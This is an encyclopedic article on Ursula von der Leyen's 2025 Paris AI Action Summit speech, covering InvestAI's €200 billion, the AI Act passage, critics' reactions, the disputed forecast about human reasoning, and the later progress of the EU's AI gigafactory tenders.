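# Ursula von der Leyen's speech at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

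## What von der Leyen said in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, addressed the closing session of the international AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris. She told an audience of government leaders, executives and researchers that Europe could still lead in artificial intelligence (AI). She announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment in AI in Europe. In EU budget language, "mobilising" money includes prompting others to spend it, so the EU itself would not pay the full €200 billion. She also promised to cut red tape while defending the AI Act, the EU's general law on the technology. The speech lasted just under twelve minutes, according to the European Commission's video record (2025). The Commission published the text as *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence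 Action Summit* (2025), reference SPEECH/25/471.

France hosted the summit and India co-chaired it. It was the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024.

### The Commission, the AI Act and the competitiveness agenda

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws, manages most of the EU's spending and can issue guidelines on how companies should apply a law. Passing or amending a law such as the AI Act needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states. The Commission also cannot levy taxes or set the size of its own budget. A Commission president who promises lighter rules can therefore only propose them or offer gentler guidance. Any money she promises has to come from budgets that governments and Parliament control, or from others she persuades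 to spend.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements depend mainly on a system's purpose. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices, must manage risks, check the quality of their data, write technical documentation and provide for human oversight. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The Act adds no new duties for most other software. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. These rules are strictest for models whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which the law presumes to carry systemic risk.

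These duties take effect in stages. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, nine days before the speech. Under the timetable at the time, the rules for general-purpose models would follow on 2 August 2025, and most of the rest, including the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, on 2 August 2026. Makers of AI for products that already needed safety approval, such as medical devices, had until 2 August 2027. So when von der Leyen promised to cut red tape, companies had almost no experience of complying with the Act, and the complaints were about future costs. The EU did not amend the law until July 2026.

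Competitiveness had been rising on the EU's agenda for more than a year. In September 2023 von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, to report on it, and he published *The future of European competitiveness* on 9 September 2024. His first priority was closing the innovation gap with the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Mario Draghi's competitiveness report sets a political test for the EU* (2024). He partly blamed the EU's own rules for that gap. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and cited the AI Act's extra requirements for the largest general-purpose models as an example of excessive precaution, in a passage reproduced in Collison's *Draghi on Europe*. People also complained at the time about unclear overlaps between the Act and the General Data Protection Regulation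 (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025).

The Commission that took office in December 2024 made competitiveness one of its priorities. On 29 January 2025 it presented the Competitiveness Compass, a plan for its five-year term that builds on Draghi's analysis. The European Commission's *Digital initiatives under the Competitiveness Compass* (2025) calls it the first major initiative of the mandate. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *A Competitiveness Compass for the EU* (2025) notes that the plan already included "AI Gigafactories" and "Apply AI", a scheme to get industry to adopt AI. In Paris thirteen days later, von der Leyen mostly added a sum of money to these plans.

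Two events abroad had made the matter more urgent. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a reasoning model that was free to download. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its share price, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025). On 21 January President Donald Trump unveiled Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to build AI infrastructure in the United States, worth at least $500 billion according to the business magazine Managers. Stargate suggested that Europe would need far more capital to stay in the race, while DeepSeek's model suggested that a latecomer with less capital could still catch up. Von der Leyen made both points in her speech without naming Stargate or DeepSeek.

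### Vance and Macron

The summit's second morning opened with a short talk by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and a longer one by Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister. JD Vance, the US vice-president, took the stage at 10:50, according to Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*. He spoke for about fifteen minutes, judging by the transcript in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He asked for international rules that foster AI instead of strangling it, and urged Europeans in particular to meet the technology with optimism. He also argued for distrusting demands for safety rules because they often come from dominant companies, which stand to gain if smaller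 rivals cannot afford to comply.

Vance criticised two EU laws by name. He described the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, as a means of policing opinion, and he objected to the legal costs the GDPR puts on small firms. Many reports describe his remarks as an attack on Europe's AI rules. His general warning about overregulation plainly covers the AI Act, but he did not name it or make any specific complaint about it.

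Von der Leyen spoke after Vance and talked about investment without responding to his criticism, as heise online's *AI summit in Paris* reports. Vance had probably left before she began, according to a French television journalist's account relayed in Brussels Signal's *US VP Vance slams EU censorship at Paris AI Summit* (2025). The two met that afternoon at the American ambassador's residence, where, in front of reporters, she praised the part of his speech about optimism. Sanger noted that she did not mention the "gaping divide on strategy".

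Macron delivered his best-known line of the summit the evening before this session, while closing the first day, though reports often place it in this one. "We will simplify," he promised, and Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world", in the wording of Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*. The official French record, Macron (2025), *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, has "synchronize". He complained of slowness, giving authorisations and clinical trials as examples. He wanted France to approve data centres the way it had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral, with a fixed deadline and one person in charge. He did not mention the AI Act, but he told the audience that von der Leyen would present a European AI strategy the next day and that it would be a chance to simplify regulation, so her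 listeners had reason to expect her to address simplification.

On 11 February, Macron put more weight on the need for rules. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said shortly after Vance's speech (Oman Observer, *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron*). Later that day, he warned entrepreneurs at the start-up campus Station F that if America and China were the only champions, Europe might have the world's best rules and nothing to regulate (The National, 2025).

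### From safety to adoption

Von der Leyen began by saying that three new generations of more powerful models had appeared since the first summit in the series, and that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year. She drew no conclusion about risk from that forecast. She said past summits had laid the groundwork for safety and this one was about action. She wanted Europe to be "one of the leading AI continents", which she said meant "embracing a way of life where AI is everywhere".

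She then turned to the claim that Europe had already lost to the United States and China. "I disagree," she said, because "the AI race is far from over" and global leadership was "still up for grabs". She argued first that the frontier keeps moving, so nobody's lead is safe. Quotations often stop there, but she also argued that adoption had barely started in the main sectors of the economy. "This is where Europe can truly lead the race," she said of industrial applications. She thus made her boldest claim of leadership about using AI, and said only that the contest to build the most capable models was still open.

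Von der Leyen said Europe should not copy others because it had its own "brand" of AI with three features. It concentrated on complex applications that drew on European industrial data and manufacturing know-how. It brought together people from different countries and disciplines, as Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, does. It also embraced open source, the practice of publishing software for others to use and modify. As evidence that this was working, she said the number of European unicorns, start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, had grown tenfold in a few years, but she did not give the starting number or the years. The industrial data are a real and fairly specific advantage. Open source is harder to claim as a European trait, since the most discussed open model that month came from China.

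### AI factories, gigafactories and CERN

The first of her two lines of action was computing power. Von der Leyen said the EU had set up "a record of 12 AI factories" within months and was investing €10 billion in them. AI factories are EU-backed centres that give start-ups and researchers access to a public supercomputer, along with data and support. She said the investment was already under way and called it the largest public investment in AI in the world. She also said it would unlock more than ten times as much private money.

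The Commission's other statements from those two days do not fully support that. In its press release, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the Commission wrote that it had announced seven AI factories in December and would soon announce five more. It added that the €10 billion came from the EU and the member states together. Von der Leyen had told a smaller meeting the day before that seven were running and five were "in the making", so twelve was the planned total.

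The next level was to be AI gigafactories, which she described as very large data and computing infrastructure for training very large models. Her proposal to fund them fits a little awkwardly with her earlier statement that Europe should focus on adoption, because their main purpose is frontier work. She did not explain how the EU would divide its effort between adoption and frontier work.

Von der Leyen compared the gigafactories to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that houses the world's largest particle accelerator. She said CERN lets "the best and the brightest minds in the world" work together, and that the gigafactories would do the same for researchers, entrepreneurs and investors. Companies could pool their data in a safe space modelled on the European Health Data Space, the EU's framework for sharing medical records.

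She had compared the gigafactories with CERN more fully on 10 February, in a speech to European leaders and company heads at the Élysée Palace (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*). She conceded that "of course there are differences", and said the gigafactories would need more capital and the private sector "fully involved". These differences are large, because governments pay for CERN and its researchers study basic physics without competing to bring products to market. Companies that train models in a gigafactory will often be competitors, with good reason to keep their data and methods to themselves. The comparison works best for access, since a shared machine serves people who could never afford their own. Access was also her main point at the Élysée. She contrasted the plan with similar projects by leading American companies and said that in Europe computing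 power would not be "a monopoly of a few". She gave the example of hospitals that could safely train models on the medical images and genomic data they hold.

### The passage on the AI Act

The AI Act takes up four or five sentences of the speech, in the middle of the section on gigafactories. Von der Leyen said that AI "needs the confidence of people and has to be safe", and that this was the purpose of the Act, which provides "one single set of safety rules across the European Union", for 450 million people, "instead of 27 different national regulations". She said that "safety is in the interest of business", but acknowledged that "we have to make it easier" and that "we have to cut red tape. And we will."

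She defended the Act largely on commercial grounds. A company that sells across the EU faces one law where it might have faced 27, so on this view the Act simplifies regulation. This is a sound argument for having a single set of rules, but not for any particular level of strictness. She did not mention the bans, the high-risk systems or fundamental rights.

The promise is even less specific. It is unclear what "it" refers to in "make it easier", and she named no article of the Act that she would change, no duty she would delay and no date for a proposal. Guidelines and standard forms would have kept the promise as she worded it, and so would a new law that reopened the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had gone slightly further at the same summit. *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence* (Bortoletto, 2025) quotes her as saying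 that "we need to review our rules" because they overlapped too much, and that the EU would apply the AI Act in a "very innovation-friendly" manner.

The wording varies a little between sources, because the Commission published the text with the usual note to check it against delivery. Reuters' *Quotes from EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit* reports her as saying "I know that we have to make it easier", followed by the same promise to cut red tape. The full headline of Adamson and Madhani (2025), *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, which is widely available, wrongly attributes "We have to cut red tape and we will" to Vance, but the article itself correctly quotes von der Leyen.

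### The €200 billion and the Global South

The second line of action was money. She said computing power needs a great deal of capital at once, from public and private sources. She welcomed the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of more than 60 European companies that had launched the day before, and described it as pledging €150 billion. With InvestAI, she said, "we can top up by EUR 50 billion", and so "we aim to mobilise a total of EUR 200 billion". Others had therefore already announced three quarters of the €200 billion. She did not say who would pay the remaining €50 billion, or over how many years.

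She closed by saying that cooperative AI could appeal to partners in the Global South and that the EU supported the "AI Foundation" starting that day. This was Current AI, a public-private body for AI in the public interest with €400 million in backing, according to French Tech Journal's *AI Summit For Action Day 2*. She did not promise these partners any EU funds.

### What comes from the other two texts

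News reports often merge the speech with the working-meeting remarks and the press release. The details that make InvestAI sound like a worked-out plan appear only in the press release, where the European Commission announced a €20 billion European fund to finance four gigafactories. Each would have around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as the AI factories then under construction. The written speech has none of these figures, but Adamson and Madhani report the €20 billion as part of von der Leyen's announcement. She may have added it aloud, since she departed from her script in places, but it is not in the extracts Reuters published. The split into €150 billion and €50 billion is in the speech but not in the press release.

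| | Working meeting, 10 February | Speech, 11 February | Press release, 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories | 7 running, 5 in the making | 12 "set up" | 7 announced, 5 to come |
| Comparison with CERN | Yes, with its limits | Yes | Yes |
| €200 billion | No | Yes, as 150 plus 50 | Yes, without the split |
| €20 billion fund, four sites, 100,000 chips each | No | No | Yes |
| AI Act | No | Yes | No |
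| Promise to cut red tape | No | Yes | No |

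## How observers judged the speech

Few people reviewed von der Leyen's speech on its own. Most commentary that week covered the whole summit and its declaration of principles, which some 60 countries signed but the United States and Britain did not. Supporters of her announcements thought that shared computing power would let Europe lead in industrial AI. American officials and many large companies saw regulation as the real obstacle. Some journalists and analysts doubted the funding she announced, and civil society groups thought that competition had taken priority over safety and rights.

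### Supporters and the case for industrial AI

The warmest praise came from the institutions that would carry out the plan. In the European Commission's press release, Virkkunen said it was "a historical day". Nadia Calviño, president of the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, said her bank was "stepping up support" for AI because the technology drives innovation and productivity. Both were helping to announce the plan, so their approval is weak evidence of its quality.

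*AI Action Summit*, a press release presenting the views of four professors at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, called the €200 billion announcement a "strong signal". The professors argued that American companies mostly pursue general intelligence by making generative models larger, and that this approach has fundamental limits. Such models recognise patterns well, but their workings are hard to explain or verify. DFKI's alternative is "neuro-explicit" AI, which combines these models with explicit knowledge and logical rules so that people can check how a system reached a decision. Hospitals and makers of autonomous machines need such evidence before they can rely on a product. On this view, the AI Act's transparency requirements could help European suppliers.

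If scaling has fundamental limits, that would support von der Leyen's claim that Europe could lead in industrial applications, for which she had given little argument. It would also make the gigafactories harder to justify as the centre of a European strategy, because they are designed to train very large models. DFKI welcomed them anyway, as a step towards technological independence. As a research institute, it also stood to gain from more public spending on AI.

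Start-ups were also hopeful, according to *European start-ups confident AI race not lost to the US and China* (Khatsenkova, 2025), and DeepSeek had given them a reason to be. A French official who helped organise the summit complained that some players wanted everyone to believe it was "game over", and said the news from China showed otherwise (*Europe tries to close the large gap as the global AI race*, The Irish Times, 2025). On that view, even a small European company might catch up if it had access to a public supercomputer.

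But DeepSeek's success can also be an argument against the gigafactories. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made this point in *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*, her analysis of the plan with which the Commission followed up the speech in April 2025. She wrote that European start-ups were already using similar techniques to train smaller models at a fraction of the usual cost, which seemed to her at odds with a massive build-up of computing power. She was also surprised that the plan barely mentioned open source, which von der Leyen had presented in Paris as a mark of European AI.

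### Companies that wanted fewer rules

Vance had argued against heavy regulation earlier that day. The companies in the EU AI Champions Initiative, whose €150 billion von der Leyen welcomed, made a similar argument more diplomatically. They wanted to work with the Commission and national governments on a "drastically simplified regulatory framework for AI", according to The European Conservative.

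More than 20 investors, including Blackstone and KKR, attached a condition to the €150 billion. According to the launch text in Electronic Specifier's *€150 billion for AI-related opportunities in Europe*, they would invest "when Europe succeeds in creating" a transparent, targeted and competition-driven framework for AI with viable investment opportunities. Von der Leyen called the €150 billion a pledge and did not mention the condition.

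The companies shared von der Leyen's goal but disagreed with her about what stood in the way. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who runs the European business of General Catalyst, the American venture capital firm that leads the initiative, said Europe could seize a "generational opportunity by leading in applied AI", above all in manufacturing, energy, healthcare and defence (quoted in Process Excellence Network's *EU launches InvestAI & AI Champions initiatives, scraps AI Liability Directive*). The companies' best argument is that von der Leyen's plan depended on private capital, which can go elsewhere. If investors expect high legal costs in Europe, a public subsidy may only compensate them for a problem the EU created.

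There was little evidence in February 2025 that the AI Act was deterring investment, because most of its duties had not yet taken effect. Investors could still have been holding back in anticipation of them, but their stated condition does not mention the Act. They also asked for viable investment opportunities, which lighter rules would not create by themselves.

Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs Evident, a London research firm that tracks AI in finance, explained Europe's lag differently in *Can EU's €200B 'InvestAI' Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*, published in Communications of the ACM later in 2025. She said that large American banks such as JP Morgan Chase began to focus on AI in 2016, while European companies were only now starting to think that way. She blamed a shortage of AI suppliers and of people who know how to build the technology into a business. The Commission did not propose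 the AI Act until 2021, so the Act cannot explain a gap that opened in 2016, though other EU laws may have contributed to it.

Others argued that the EU should pursue both rules and investment. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for instance, urged the EU in May to combine rigorous standards with "an aggressive industrial policy". Von der Leyen had offered a milder version of this approach.

### Doubts about the money

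The first sceptic to respond was Mary Lennighan, a telecoms journalist, who wrote on the day of the speech. In *Europe not late to the AI race, von der Leyen insists*, Lennighan (2025) argued that governments often produce large AI figures by grouping or relabelling existing projects, and that Europe was now doing the same. Her best evidence was the Commission's own statement that its initial funding would come from existing programmes. She thought shared computing was a laudable aim, but saw the announcement as "little more than a bid to steal the AI limelight" from the United States and China.

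Caroli was less dismissive. She warned that such announcements "must always be taken with a grain of salt", since most of the €200 billion was private and there was less new public money than it seemed. But she also called InvestAI "a marked shift compared to past years", partly because the European Investment Bank would be directly involved.

Mark Halper, who wrote the article in Communications of the ACM, tried to find out who would pay. EU officials declined several requests to discuss their progress in lining up contributors, and a spokesperson pointed him to the Champions, who also declined an interview. Their spokeswoman wrote that "the key capital allocators stand ready to activate €150 billion" and gave no further details. Halper therefore had no way to check whether the money was there, though this does not show that it was missing. In the same article, Mousavizadeh complained about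 speed, saying she was "very skeptical" because she saw no evidence that the EU understood the urgency.

Even careful observers had trouble with the remaining €50 billion, whose source von der Leyen had not specified. Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025), an AFP news agency report, treated it as the EU's own contribution. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies technology and democracy, called it "public funding" in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Torchio (2025) put the public share at €58 billion.

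### Safety and rights

In a DFRLab analysis, Mark Scott wrote that the EU had until recently been the "gold standard" for AI rules, but that its leaders made clear in Paris that competition, "and not safety", was now their major focus. He cited Macron's promise to simplify and von der Leyen's passage about leading in industrial applications. Bortoletto likewise thought Brussels "appeared to align with Washington".

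Scott was right about the emphasis. Von der Leyen gave the AI Act only a few sentences and treated safety as something earlier summits had dealt with. But she defended the Act to an audience that had just heard Vance, and AFP reported her remarks as a defence. The claim that safety was no longer a major focus goes somewhat further than her text.

ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, also criticised her by name. Its *AI Summit* (2025) says that leaders like von der Leyen "painted an almost entirely positive picture" of AI. The group feared weaker enforcement of the AI Act and a "race to the bottom", in which governments drop safeguards to attract investment. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net wrote in *AI Action Summit* (2025) that Macron and von der Leyen seemed "determined to trim the few principles" in the Act. It described the Act as already full of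 exceptions and reliant on self-regulation by industry. Von der Leyen had promised only to make "it" easier, so both groups were predicting what she would do.

ARTICLE 19 said that the summit's discussion concentrated on private companies and neglected the use of AI in welfare, migration and law enforcement, where some of the most serious risks arise. The same is true of von der Leyen's speech. Her only argument for safety was that it is in the interest of business. That argument works for customers, who can refuse a product they distrust, but it gives little protection to people applying for benefits or asylum, who usually have no such choice.

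### Criticism of the summit as a whole

Much of the harshest criticism that week was aimed at the summit or its declaration rather than at her speech. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, said science showed major risks on a timescale that leaders needed to take much more seriously. "The summit missed this opportunity," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). The American AI company Anthropic also spoke of a "missed opportunity". It wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and help measure dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons.

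*'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) collected reactions to the declaration. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI, called the declaration weak and said it ignored security threats. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London said it did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms", and that the summit could have discussed unequal access to computing power at more length. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique said the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights.

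AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated decisions, objected to the idea that Europe needed ever bigger AI, billions more euros and a looser "regulatory grip". Müller and Spielkamp argued in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that this amounted to copying the United States. The digital rights network EDRi came closer to criticising von der Leyen herself when it blamed the Commission's "de-regulation agenda" for encouraging the French government to overlook present harms. Torchio welcomed the new investment but wanted Europe to "stand its ground" on enforcement, including by keeping the AI Liability Directive, a proposal on compensation for people harmed by AI.

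These critics did not all mean the same thing by safety, so a speech that satisfied some could easily have annoyed others. Tegmark complained that Paris had "guillotined" the work on existential risk begun at Bletchley Park. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*, which quotes him, welcomed that change and called such risks a distraction from the urgent harms of existing systems.

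### The forecast about human reasoning

Near the start of her speech in Paris, von der Leyen said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." This was a roughly fair report of other people's opinions. In its statement on the summit, Anthropic said that AI systems would amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, could arrive within five years, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Both dates are later than hers, but Anthropic and Hassabis were describing something more demanding than a model that approaches human reasoning.

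Scientists later asked von der Leyen to withdraw a forecast similar to the one in her Paris speech, but their letter concerned her speech at the Annual EU Budget Conference on 20 May 2025. She said there that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought" AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, arguing for a more flexible budget (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). Her "we expect" presented the forecast as a view she shared, whereas in Paris three months earlier she had only reported what "some expect".

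The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked the Commission for the evidence. About three months later, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people: Bengio and the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The ICCL noticed that a link in the reply contained an address associated with ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used the chatbot without saying so.

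On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists (MLex, 2025, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*). They called von der Leyen's May statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and dismissed its sources as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (letter reproduced in peberanek, 2025, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*). They asked her to retract it, examine companies' claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*).

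Kris Shrishak of the ICCL and Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin argued that if such forecasts were wrong, Europeans would bear the burden of more data centres for little benefit. The Commission's April plan expected the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and the EU wanted to triple its data centre capacity. In Ireland, data centres already used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024.

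The letter named the three executives as von der Leyen's sources but left out Bengio, the fourth person on the Commission's list. Bengio does not run an AI company, and in February he had criticised the Paris summit for not taking risks seriously enough. The letter's complaint about commercial interests still applied to the other three.

A Commission spokesperson denied that the Commission was forecasting human-level AI for 2026, and said von der Leyen's point was that AI had advanced faster than people once expected, so planning had to stay flexible (RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). This reasonably explains why she raised the subject, but it fits her words less well because she had given a date. The reply relied on the difference between approaching human reasoning and reaching it, and the Commission did not explain how to measure either.

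By February 2026, the end of the one-year period mentioned in Paris, the forecast was defensible for some kinds of reasoning. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. It was less clear whether they could reason as dependably through long, unfamiliar work.

The evidence grew much stronger during 2026. Futurism reported that by June an OpenAI model had solved, without human help, what the company called "a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics". That month more than 150 professors signed the Leiden Declaration, which warned governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). The warning was soon outdated, as by December AI systems had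 solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They had also become highly capable at practical work. Anthropic's Mythos model could search large amounts of code and combine previously unknown security flaws without supervision, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*.

On any ordinary reading, models did approach human reasoning in 2026, and in parts of mathematics they surpassed most experts, so the scientists were wrong to call the forecast inaccurate. Their advice about sources is still sound, because a regulator should not depend on the companies it regulates to understand the technology. The Commission has since consulted more widely. In April 2026 its AI Office held the first meeting of an expert forum on the most advanced models. The forum's members expected "one of the most consequential technology shifts in recent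 history" (European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*).

The outcome also strengthens the case of the safety researchers in Paris. The letter's signatories thought von der Leyen took predictions of rapid progress too seriously, while Bengio and Anthropic thought governments should take them more seriously.

### What later evidence can decide

Observers disagreed about how much risk Europe should accept in exchange for growth, which is partly a matter of values. They also disagreed about two matters of fact.

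One question is how much of the €200 billion was new money and how much of it was spent. Budget decisions, signed investments and construction can show this. The other question is whether the promise to cut red tape meant weaker rules. The Champions hoped for drastic simplification, which ARTICLE 19 feared, while DFKI expected the AI Act to remain a selling point for European products. The answer depends on which duties the EU later removed or delayed, and which it only made easier to follow.

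## Whether the €200 billion was real

Most of the €200 billion was to come from private investors, and the EU's own contribution has been small so far. By December 2026 the EU had set aside about €1 billion for gigafactories, the centrepiece of InvestAI, and had not yet chosen anyone to build one.

### What made up the sum

Investors in the EU AI Champions Initiative had earmarked €150 billion of the total, or three quarters, for Europe over five years. They had stated an intention but were not bound to any project. Spread evenly, the money would come to €30 billion a year. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford University figures in Communications of the ACM, so even the full amount would not have closed the gap with the United States.

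The other €50 billion was von der Leyen's "top up". The Commission assigned €20 billion of it to a fund for gigafactories, but neither the speech nor the press release explains where the remaining €30 billion would come from or what it would pay for. The €10 billion for AI factories might account for some of it, though the Commission described that money as existing support.

*Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies preparing the bid described InvestAI as a plan to raise €30 billion for AI. That figure is the expected public and private investment in gigafactories, so it does not explain the missing €30 billion.

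The gigafactory money was supposed to go through what the European Commission called a "layered fund", in which partners hold shares with different levels of risk and return. Investors in the bottom layer take the first losses, and those above them lose money only when that layer is gone. The Commission said the EU budget would "derisk" the investment of other partners, which implies that EU money would sit at the bottom. If the EU supplied the €2 billion bottom layer of a €10 billion fund, and the fund lost €1.5 billion, the EU would bear the whole loss. A small public sum can attract a much larger private one this way, but taxpayers carry more than their share of the risk.

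The Commission planned to take its initial funding from three existing programmes: Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU, which backs private investment with EU guarantees. Governments could add money from their cohesion funds, which mainly support poorer regions. The Commission had little choice, because the EU fixes its budget for seven years at a time and the current one runs until the end of 2027. But money spent on gigafactories is no longer available for these programmes' other projects.

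The €200 billion figure was also closer to existing plans than it sounded. According to CSIS, before the Paris summit the Commission had been investing about €1 billion a year in AI and aimed to raise national and private investment to as much as €20 billion a year over the decade. At that rate, investment would reach €200 billion in ten years. InvestAI would have roughly doubled the rate if all its money had arrived within five years.

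### The claims about AI factories

The number of AI factories soon passed the 12 that von der Leyen had counted in Paris. The Commission added six to the original seven in March 2025, and by July 2026 there were 19, though not all were finished. The Commission had expected the early ones to be fully operational by the end of 2025. But in July 2026 EuroHPC, the joint body of the EU and participating countries that buys supercomputers, was still "overseeing the implementation" of the 19, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

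There is less support for her claim that the €10 billion for these centres was the largest public investment in AI in the world. The Commission's press release repeated the claim without comparing the sum with any other government's spending. CSIS found only €7 billion that the Commission and member states had already committed, and traced it to EuroHPC, which also runs supercomputers for other kinds of research. It also cited Stanford data showing the EU was catching up with the United States in public investment in AI up to 2023, so the United States was still ahead. The Commission may have meant that no other single programme was as large, but it gave no figures to check.

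She also expected the €10 billion to unlock more than ten times as much private money. For the gigafactories, which are much more commercial, the Commission now hopes that up to €10 billion of public money will bring in €20 billion.

### Whether private money counts

CSIS found that little of the €200 billion was new public money, and Communications of the ACM ended its inquiry by asking whether the sum "even exists for that purpose". The best reply is that von der Leyen promised only to mobilise the money, so a small EU share is not in itself a failure.

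A harder question is whether InvestAI brought about investment that would not otherwise have happened. The Champions had announced their €150 billion first, so InvestAI can hardly have caused the pledge, but it could still help turn the pledge into investment. To show that, the Commission would have to list the deals and explain which depended on public support. EuroHPC's July 2026 announcement of the gigafactory tender contains no such list and does not mention InvestAI.

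The gigafactories are easier to track than the rest of the €200 billion because they needed a new law, a budget and a public tender.

### From expressions of interest to a tender

In 2025 the Commission informally asked companies whether they wanted to build a gigafactory. It received 76 proposals and planned to choose only four or five, according to Ara's *Móra la Nova competes with 75 rivals to host the AI gigafactory* (2025). The respondents included data centre operators, telecoms and power companies, and investors. The Commission said their number "went well beyond the Commission expectations" (PYMNTS's *European Commission Reports ‘Very High Momentum and Interest’ in AI Infrastructure*). The European Investment Bank later agreed to help such groups turn their proposals into projects that lenders would finance, and said it might invest alongside them, according to Digital Watch's *EU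 partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*.

In September 2025 von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming" and said, "We are massively investing in European AI Gigafactories." Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes both remarks. The second was premature because the companies had only expressed interest and the EU did not yet have the legal means to support them.

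On 16 January 2026, the Council of the European Union adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, which extended EuroHPC's mandate to AI gigafactories. It limits the EU's contribution to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment and requires one or more participating states to pay at least as much. The consortium that builds the site pays the rest and all the running costs.

EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026, seven to ten months later than the Commission had planned. It offered support for up to seven sites. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and private investors another €20 billion, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Eighteen member states had signed the agreement to buy computing time together.

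Much of the public money is conditional. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put the EU's maximum share at €5 billion, of which €1 billion comes from the current budget. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028 to 2034 budget, which member states have not yet agreed, and on the EU setting up a successor to EuroHPC. National governments are supposed to match the first €1 billion, which would bring public money for the first phase to about €2 billion.

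The tender divides the sites into two lots. Lot 1 is for four medium-sized gigafactories and Lot 2 is for three large ones. The sites in both lots would start small and expand if the later funding arrives. The table's plan for five sites comes from an October 2025 policy brief by Sieker.

| | February 2025 | October 2025 | Tender, first phase | Tender, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 4 | 5 | Up to 7 | Up to 7 |
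| Chips per site | About 100,000 | At least 100,000 | At least 25,000 (Lot 1) or 40,000 (Lot 2) | At least 75,000 (Lot 1) or 100,000 (Lot 2) |
| Total chips | About 400,000 | At least 500,000 | At least 220,000 | At least 600,000 |
| EU money per site | Not stated | Not stated | €100 million or €200 million | Up to €500 million or €1 billion |

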